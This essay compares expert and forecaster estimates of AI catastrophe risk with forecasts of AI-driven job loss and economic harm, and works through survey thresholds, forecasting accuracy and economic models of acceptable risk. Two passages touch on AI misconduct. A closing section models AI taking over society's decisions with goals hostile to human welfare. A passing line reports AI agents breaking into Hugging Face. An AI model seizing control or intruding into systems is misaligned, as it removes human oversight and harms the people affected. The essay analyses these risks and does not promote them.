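News reports have encouraged that reading. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens by giving one-in-five odds that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The article gives the full definition later, but many readers will remember only the millions of deaths.

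A catastrophe under this definition does not have to kill anyone. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 would easily pass the financial threshold, since the Japanese government put its cost at 21.5 trillion yen, more than $180 billion at the time. But the evacuation killed a few thousand people at most, and the government has attributed only one death to radiation.

The threshold for infrastructure could be lower still. Saeri and colleagues describe it as continental or global collapse, but their example is "multiple countries without power". Spain and Portugal both lost power for most of a day in April 2025. A strict reader wouldn't call that a continental collapse, but it might count under the example.

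The comments show that at least some experts were thinking about money. One wrote that cyberattacks already cause more economic damage each year than the catastrophic threshold, but put that threshold at $20 billion, a fifth of the real figure. A comment about financial scams makes the same mistake. The comments are anonymous, so one person may have written both. The researchers published only a few comments for each risk, so it is impossible to tell how many experts made this error.

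Other estimates also suggest that most of the 21% doesn't come from the risk of a million deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on biological risks, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.5% a year once AI could match top virologists on a written test. That comes to about 7% over five years, for a death toll only a tenth as large. War and attacks on infrastructure would have to add a lot to that to reach 21%. The Delphi experts could be more pessimistic, but the financial threshold is a more obvious explanation.

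The chances for different risks can't be added together either. MIT News quotes a second Axios article, which reports a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities with mitigation and "another 12% chance" from weapons. But if an AI model helped someone make a virus, the same epidemic could count under both. The study also doesn't support an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, which is the result if all 18 risks that experts rated at 10% or more were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the categories into one number because they overlap and interact.

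### Would an ordinary recession count?

The $100 billion threshold is about 0.3% of America's yearly output of $32 trillion. If the American economy usually grew by 2% a year, a year without growth would leave output about $640 billion lower than expected, more than six times the threshold. Every US recession since 1948 would pass the threshold at today's prices. There has been about one every six or seven years, so the chance of one in any five-year period is roughly even.

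The survey asked only about harm from AI. The relevant risk covers inequality, lost jobs and worse working conditions, so a crash caused by disappointed investors might not count. If experts counted only recessions that began because AI took people's jobs, a figure of 11–19% would be reasonable.

But AI could reach the dollar threshold without causing a recession, if about 1.2 million displaced workers lost $84,000 each. Under Joseph Briggs's forecast of 15 million displaced workers over ten years, the United States alone would reach 1.2 million in about ten months. Anyone who took the threshold literally and accepted a forecast like that should have put the chance of a catastrophe close to 100%.

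If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion. One of the experts pointed out that this loss would count as catastrophic even though it was "entirely possible in benign or flourishing paths for the future". The people who used the cheaper software could together gain much more than the engineers lost, but the survey provided no way to subtract one from the other.

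The low rating may mean that most experts doubted there would be much displacement by 2030. The labour market so far partly supports that view, since the American layoffs that companies have attributed to AI would cost the workers far less than $100 billion. Or the experts may have followed the scale's wording instead of its number. The scale describes catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse", a term few people would use for a loss of 0.3% of GDP. Experts who took it to mean something like a depression would have given a much lower figure than those who calculated the total loss.

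If that is what happened, the experts judged unemployment by a stricter standard than cyberattacks, at least when they thought about cyberattacks in dollars. Economic disruption would then look less dangerous than weapons partly because people find it hard to call widespread but survivable losses a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found the thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social and economic change.

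A financial threshold based on the value of a statistical life would shift the result the other way. At $13.7 million a death, a million deaths correspond to $13.7 trillion. Even 15 million displaced workers, at $84,000 each, would lose only about $1.3 trillion, and the IMF's worst case for an AI crash is a loss of about the same size for 2028. Neither would come close to the threshold by 2030, so nearly all of the catastrophic risk would be physical, though a loss of more than $1 trillion would still ruin a great many people.

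### How far to trust the percentages

Saeri and colleagues say their experts specialize in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting. Earlier research found that such specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their peers. Saeri and colleagues note that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that is weak support, since estimates of 2% and 20% would meet the same standard.

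The format of the question may have pushed the numbers up too. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people asked to divide probability among several categories tend to spread it too evenly. Someone who divided the 100 points equally would give catastrophe a 20% chance, almost exactly what the experts gave it for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts didn't simply divide the points equally, because that would give a mean severity of 3.0 and theirs was 3.49. But this bias could help explain why they gave every risk, including toxic content and worse performance for some groups of users, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigation.

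After repeated rounds, experts still disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, especially for risks with no historical record. An average of 21% can come from a group that mostly agrees on 21%, or from one in which some people say 2% and others 60%. A government would want to know which, because in the second case its decision would depend mostly on which experts it believed.

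Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, told MIT Sloan that people would find a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That comparison is fair if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less convincing if it is $100 billion in losses, which ordinary recessions exceed without leading to calls to close the banks. Peter Slattery, another of the researchers, makes a more modest claim in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He says the study identifies what experts consider worth attention now, not what will definitely happen.

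The answers are also more than a year old. The experts finished in November 2025, before Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They might rate cyberattacks higher today. They would have another year of employment figures, which show weaker hiring of young people but no mass displacement. Repeating the survey with separate questions about deaths and money would show whether the gap between the two risks has widened and how much of it depends on the $100 billion threshold.

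## What do forecasters predict for each?

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge deaths, lost money and much else in a single answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about economic disruption and physical harm separately, in surveys that use similar scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Economists mostly expect AI to be far more capable by then, but they expect the American economy to look much as it does now. AI experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

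### Strong AI in a nearly normal economy

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questions took about eight hours to answer, and only 3% of the economists and AI experts the researchers contacted finished. The researchers also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. Weighting the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location changed the results little.

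The survey describes three possible levels of AI ability by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, completes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but employers don't need to have adopted it.

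On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. Each figure is the chance that a panel of experts would pick that scenario as the best overall match, so the rapid one could be picked without every detail coming true.

The table shows the economists' median forecasts for the United States. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile and reflect both each economist's uncertainty and the disagreement among economists.

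| Measure | Starting point | Forecast for 2030 | Forecast for 2030 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% (0.7–4.6%) | 3.3% (1.2–6.4%) |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% (56.9–65.2%) | about 59% (53.1–64.4%) |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
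| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 |

The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It has been falling for two decades, mainly because the population is ageing. Economists expected it to fall to 61.5% by the start of 2030 even with slow AI progress, and to about 59% with rapid progress, so only the difference of about 2.5 percentage points is due to rapid progress. The annual rate has not been below 60% since the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

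Unemployment would be one percentage point higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. When the two measures are combined, about 58% of adults would be in work in the slow scenario and 56% in the rapid one. In a country with about 270 million people aged 16 and over, roughly 7 million fewer people would be in work in the rapid scenario.

This is a large number, but it does not mean 7 million ruined careers, because some people would retire early. They might also have more money, since economists expect median household income to be higher in the rapid scenario. But economists also expect life satisfaction to be slightly lower, at 6.5 on a ten-point scale compared with 6.7 if progress is slow.

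A more alarming figure from the survey is the loss of 10 million jobs to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), gives this figure in a sentence that covers both 2030 and 2050, so readers could easily take it as a forecast for 2030. Karger and colleagues explain in a footnote to the paper of the same title that it refers to 2050. Economists expected labor force participation that year to be 59.2% with slow AI progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. The 4.2-point gap is equivalent to about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues rounded down to 10 million. Because the figure assumes rapid progress, it does not mean economists thought AI would probably eliminate 10 million jobs, even by 2050.

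The survey's growth forecasts are five-year averages, so they are a poor measure of the risk of a financial crash. A crash that left output 1.1% lower at the end of the period, as in the IMF's worst case, would reduce average growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. An economist could expect such a crash and still forecast growth close to 2.5%.

### Why economists expect so little change

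In their written explanations, economists most often gave the same reason as Narayanan and Kapoor, that new technology spreads slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to have much effect on productivity.

Economists also expected problems such as trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset some of AI's benefits. Shortages of chips and electricity could limit the amount of AI that companies can run, however capable their models are. Some economists doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10% a year, because none ever has.

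These are good reasons to doubt an economic transformation by 2030, but some are weaker reasons to doubt job losses. Lower immigration reduces total growth but doesn't make any particular worker less likely to be displaced. A firm that can't get enough computing power might use what it has to replace its most expensive staff. Karger and colleagues also suspect that participants relied too much on the past, because the survey displayed historical figures prominently beside each question.

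Even the AI experts expected economic growth of only 3.7% a year by 2030 and 5.3% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, far below the explosive growth that some technologists describe. In the same scenario, they expected unemployment of 8% in 2050, below the 10–20% that Amodei once said AI could cause within five years.

### What economists disagree about

People often assume that economists disagree about AI's effects because they disagree about how fast the technology will improve. Tom Cunningham, who helped organise the economists' statement, argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the forecasts' variance, a measure of how widely they are spread.

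Pooling the growth rates that different economists consider possible gives a wide spread, partly because economists are unsure of their own forecasts and partly because they disagree with one another. They can be unsure or disagree about how AI will progress, or about what the economy will do once AI has reached a given level.

| Source of the spread in forecasts for 2030 | Growth | Participation |
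|---|---|---|
| Economists' own uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 78.7% | 85.2% |
| Disagreement about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 11.6% |
| Economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the economy therefore accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread as disagreement about AI. But the method exaggerates the contrast, because Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another moderate progress, any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as a disagreement about the economy. Participants may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. Karger and colleagues think this had only a small effect, since most participants who departed from the description did so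 in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work than in robotics.

AI progress was also almost certain to contribute little to the total variance, because economists expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others and gave that scenario a 14% chance. Its contribution is therefore 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or about 0.12, out of a total of about 2.2. For someone who expected rapid progress to raise growth by ten points, at the same probability, the contribution would be a hundred times as large.

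The economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts is probably the most useful result. Even if they knew how capable AI would be in 2030, most of their uncertainty about growth and participation would remain. Better AI models are therefore weak evidence of mass displacement until employers start to use them differently.

### The chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about physical harm in the ninth wave of its LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, within five years. The table gives the median expert estimate of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe.

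| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. But some doubted that a disaster would get so large, because smaller ones would probably lead governments to impose protections first.

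Assuming rapid AI progress, experts attribute about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI. They put the total risk at 15%. Those who attribute a smaller share to AI think other dangers would remain substantial on their own.

Most of the risk falls after 2030, which fits when LEAP's experts expect AGI to arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist by 2100. If it does arrive, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Under the paper's demanding definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost.

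### The chance of a smaller disaster

LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Assuming one happens by then, both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031 and an even chance of it coming by 2035.

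Multiplying these answers gives a rough probability of such an event by 2031. The result is 15.5% for experts (a quarter of 62%) and 17.5% for superforecasters (a quarter of 70%).

This is only approximate, because the median of several people's combined forecasts can differ from the product of their median answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of an event by 2050 at 40%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2031, if it happens by 2050, at 50%, 10% and 25% respectively. The medians are 62% and 25%, which multiply to 15.5%. But the experts' own chances of an event by 2031 are 20%, 6% and 22.5%, so the median is 20%. Without the individual answers, nobody can tell whether the estimate for the real survey is too high or too low.

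Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Public debate, by contrast, focuses mostly on engineered viruses and escaped AI systems. The forecasters' ranking makes sense for an event with only 50 deaths, since one faulty hospital or rail system could kill that many people and an attacker wouldn't need a virus that spreads.

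The one-in-six forecast covers more than physical harm, since a cyberattack that did $100 billion in damage would count even if nobody died. The question is also hard to apply to war. If a deadly strike on a target chosen with AI's help counts, a qualifying event may already have happened. Most forecasters seem to have had clearer cases in mind, or they would have given higher probabilities.

Harm from cybercrime will probably be much more frequent but less deadly. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 total. The median expert expected annual reported losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Many experts blamed deception, such as fake voices and personalised messages.

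Even $93 billion would be only about 0.3% of current US GDP, much less than a recession usually costs, though the FBI's figures exclude unreported crimes.

### If AI progress is rapid

In one survey, forecasters predicted that about 7 million fewer Americans would be in work by 2030 with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. In the other, forecasters gave a 1% chance that, with rapid progress, AI would kill more than 800 million people worldwide. A 1% chance of 800 million deaths is equivalent to 8 million expected deaths.

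The employment figure covers only the United States, so a fairer comparison would count only American deaths. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of the people in every country, about 34 million Americans would die. A 1% chance of that means 340,000 expected deaths, or one for every 21 people out of work. If both forecasts are right, and one death is worse than 21 people losing their work, then physical harm is the greater risk under rapid AI progress.

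Adding deaths caused by job loss wouldn't change the result. At the average excess death rate among displaced men in Pennsylvania, 7 million people out of work would mean about 8,400 extra deaths a year.

Rapid progress is unlikely, however. If the 14% chance is right, and the catastrophe risk in every other case is as low as with slow progress, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is about 0.2%, or about 70,000 expected American deaths. Economists' overall forecast for labour force participation was half a percentage point below their forecast for slow progress, a difference of about 1.4 million people. That is about one expected death for every 19 people who leave the labour force, nearly the same ratio as before. This calculation probably understates the catastrophe risk, because moderate progress is likely to be more dangerous than slow progress.

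Comparing the most likely economic outcome with the worst physical one would be unfair, because the economic outcome could also be much worse than expected. In the rapid scenario, economists gave a 10% chance that participation would be below 53.1%, which would mean more than 20 million fewer people in the labour force than with slow progress. Forecasts for 2050 are much more uncertain, with a 10% chance in the same scenario that participation falls below 45.5%. But even 20 million people out of work would be only 59 for each expected American death at a 1% risk.

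The comparison depends mostly on the 1% estimate, which nobody can check by observation. If the true chance is 0.1%, more than 200 people would be out of work for each expected death, and many people might think the economic harm was greater.

### Why the MIT panel's figures are so much higher

In Saeri and colleagues' survey, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone at 21%. That is 21 times the chance LEAP's experts gave for a global catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, and more than 260 times the chance they gave if it is slow. The estimates differ mostly because the two surveys define "catastrophe" differently.

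LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths, while Saeri and colleagues' requires none. On the scale published by MIT FutureTech, catastrophes include a total surveillance state and the global collapse of democracy. LEAP's experts gave about a 25% chance, assuming rapid progress, that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Someone who counted that as a catastrophe would give a much higher probability of catastrophe than someone who counted only deaths.

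The forecasts are closer when the definitions are more alike. LEAP's smaller event has the same $100 billion financial threshold as Saeri and colleagues' event, and its implied probability of 15–18% is close to their experts' 21%. But LEAP's death threshold is only 50, compared with a million, which should make its event much more likely. Saeri and colleagues' experts therefore still seem more pessimistic after allowing for the different definitions.

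One reason may be that the 21% figure is for a business-as-usual scenario, whereas LEAP's forecasters could allow for new safety measures and expected some. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The results also depend on how each study combined its answers. Saeri and colleagues reported averages, whereas LEAP reported medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 41%, the average is 5% but the median is 1%. A median can hide a serious warning from a minority that turns out to be right, so it isn't always the better summary.

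### How well have forecasters done so far?

The first large attempt to compare experts and superforecasters on these questions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to make forecasts, try to persuade one another and revise their answers. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with about 2% for the median superforecaster.

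The two groups still disagreed widely after months of discussion. A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. All the worried participants were experts in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

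Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly by predicting political events, and they have been worse at predicting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential* reviews the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled. On the four questions about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025.

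Forecasters underestimated some technologies, but they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did. Across all the settled questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

That result is encouraging for the economists' forecasts, because participation changes slowly and simple trends often predict such measures well. It is less helpful for judging forecasts of catastrophes, because a rule that predicts no change will be right every year until a catastrophe happens.

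In an earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks between 2021 and 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI since then. In late summer 2025, LEAP asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), and a 20% chance by 2030, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. In November 2026, a mathematician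 at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

Forecasts of AI's programming ability have gone out of date even faster. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by the time a human expert would need. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

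Specialists have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that AI would have an even chance of completing 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. The best result then was about five hours, but within weeks a new model had reached about 12, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. In March, Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such abilities were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

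Tests may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could complete at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If Naam is right, economists could have underestimated AI's test scores and still be right about jobs. The gap would be less reassuring about hacking, because attackers can keep trying.

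Superforecasters now seem less sceptical than they were. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. In February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the forecasting test ForecastBench by 2028. By July, AI had probably matched them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of the February forecasts misrepresented the full report.

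None of this shows whose estimate of the catastrophe risk is best. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much danger they expected by 2100. Large groups of forecasters are generally well calibrated, meaning events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. But a study of about a million questions found systematic bias in some of the highest-stakes areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

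If forecasters are still underestimating AI, the 14% chance of rapid progress is too low. LEAP's panel gave that scenario a higher probability in February 2026 than Karger and colleagues' participants had. Doubling the 14% to 28% would raise the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from about 0.2% to 0.3%, and AI's expected effect on participation from about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Both harms would grow by more than half, so faster progress alone would hardly affect which looks greater.

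## How do economists weigh a likely loss against an unlikely catastrophe?

Economists can calculate how probable a catastrophe would have to be to outweigh a likely loss. People then only have to judge whether the true probability is above or below this break-even figure, which is easier than estimating the probability itself.

Suppose AI displaces 10 million American workers by 2030, which is faster than Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects. If each earned $60,000 a year and loses 1.4 years' pay, the total loss is $840 billion. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $13.7 million, so this loss is equivalent to about 61,000 deaths. A disaster that would kill a million people therefore has the larger expected harm if its probability is above 6.1%. For a disaster that would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, the break-even probability is 0.008%.

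The table changes one assumption at a time. The last row values each death in proportion to average world income, which is less than a sixth of the American average.

| Assumption | Deaths equivalent to the job losses | Break-even chance, 1 million deaths | Break-even chance, 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 61,000 | 6.1% | 0.008% |
| $10 million per death | 84,000 | 8.4% | 0.011% |
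| Five years of extra deaths among displaced workers included | 121,000 | 12% | 0.015% |
| Each worker loses 2.8 years' pay, as in a deep recession | 123,000 | 12% | 0.015% |
| $2.1 million per death | 394,000 | 39% | 0.05% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Both figures exceed every value in the last column, so a catastrophe of that size has the larger expected harm in every row.

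For smaller disasters, the expected losses are much closer. If AI gave attackers as much help as Righetti's model of bioterrorism assumes, it would add about 0.85 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, or about 3.4% over four years. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 84,000 expected deaths, compared with the 61,000 deaths equivalent to the job losses. But nobody has shown that AI can give that much help.

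### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the job losses as certain. If the chance of losing 10 million jobs were only one in four, every break-even figure would be a quarter as large.

It also leaves out what employers and customers gain from AI. If those gains equaled three quarters of the workers' losses, the net loss would be $210 billion, and a 1.5% chance of a disaster with a million deaths would be enough to match it.

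However, subtracting the gains from the losses hides who loses money. A loss of $840 billion spread over 340 million Americans is about $2,500 each, which most people could manage. If 10 million workers bore the same loss, it would be $84,000 each, and some would lose their homes. A dollar usually matters more to someone who has just lost a salary than to a shareholder, so the net figure understates the harm.

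The result depends even more on whose deaths are counted. The calculation compares American job losses with deaths worldwide. If the US government counted only Americans, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of them would mean 34 million deaths, and the break-even chance would be 0.18%. Combining the forecasts for slow and rapid progress gave an overall chance of about 0.2%, so the two harms would be almost equal. But this assumes the job losses are certain, and economists expect only about 7 million fewer Americans in work even if progress is rapid.

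### How much danger is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has built models that include AI's benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth.

In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using it at any time and keep what it has gained. One more year is worthwhile as long as

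δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. The cost of another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. If the risk were 2% a year, the cost would be 12% and society should never start.

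As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, meaning how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones measures well-being as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where c is consumption, γ is risk aversion, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is exactly 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. When γ is 2, v rises in step with consumption, and an increase of 57% is enough.

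| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using AI | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

In the second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of total well-being without AI to total well-being with it.

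| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% because well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, people today are at 6 and the ceiling is 7, so unlimited wealth could add only one seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which leaves the other half, or 7.1% of the maximum.

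People in the model would accept a much greater risk for longer lives than for more money, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. If AI halved the death rate, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years, and people would accept a risk of more than one in four for that.

Economists expect much less growth than this by 2030, forecasting only about one percentage point more per year if AI progress is rapid than if it isn't. With v at 6, one extra point of growth is worth an extinction risk of up to 0.17% a year, whatever the level of risk aversion. The institute's experts gave a 1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid. Depending on how many people died, each person's risk would be between 0.025% and 0.25% a year. That range includes values above and below 0.17%, so the extra growth may or may not be worth the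 danger, even if the forecasts are correct.

These models can't be used to rank economic disruption against physical harm, because they include only average consumption. If 10 million people lost their jobs while the average rose, the models would show a gain. Jones points out that poorer people would be more willing to risk catastrophe for growth, because extra money is worth more to them. But poorer people could also be the ones who lose their jobs, and they would then face that risk without receiving the extra money.

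### How much is it worth spending on safety?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The answer is the product of three numbers:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

In this formula, s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, the product of the three terms is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income.

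The full model gives a much higher figure because spending is more effective in it. Jones assumes that half of a 1% risk is avoidable, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones places no value on future generations in this calculation. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them, the best policy was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

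The model's cases for spending nothing include a risk of 0.1%, with the other assumptions unchanged. Each person would face that risk if AI had a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. Taken literally, the model could therefore justify spending nothing on the danger before 2030, even if AI progress is rapid.

That conclusion would be wrong because the model assumes that safety is very expensive. In the model, spending the first 1% of a year's GDP, about $320 billion in the United States, removes only 0.7% of the avoidable risk. In practice, safeguards on AI models and DNA orders would cost a tiny fraction of that. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey thought these safeguards would remove about two thirds of the epidemic risk, even in a scenario where AI helped non-experts make influenza.

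Jones's figure of 180 also allows a rough comparison between a financial crash and a catastrophe. In the IMF's worst case, the output loss is 1.1%. If everyone consumed that much less for one year, the harm would equal a 0.006% risk of death for each person (1.1% ÷ 180). A 0.08% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is only slightly worse, at 0.008% per person. With rapid AI progress, the risk of death is at least 0.1%, which is at least 16 times as bad as the crash. But this comparison treats the crash as certain, and the IMF considers it unlikely.

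### Why one model allows almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious. They consider an AI that can do all human work and takes over society's main decisions, and they divide the path to extinction or permanent loss of human power into four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Such an AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is a probability p₄ that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If all four probabilities were 50%, the chance of doom would be about 19%.

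They then compare a future in which AI takes over and the economy grows by 30% a year with one in which people stay in charge and it grows by 1.75%. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, they find that the first future is better only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. That limit rises to 45% if risk aversion is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if it is 2, which is several thousand times lower than Jones's limit of 4.9%.

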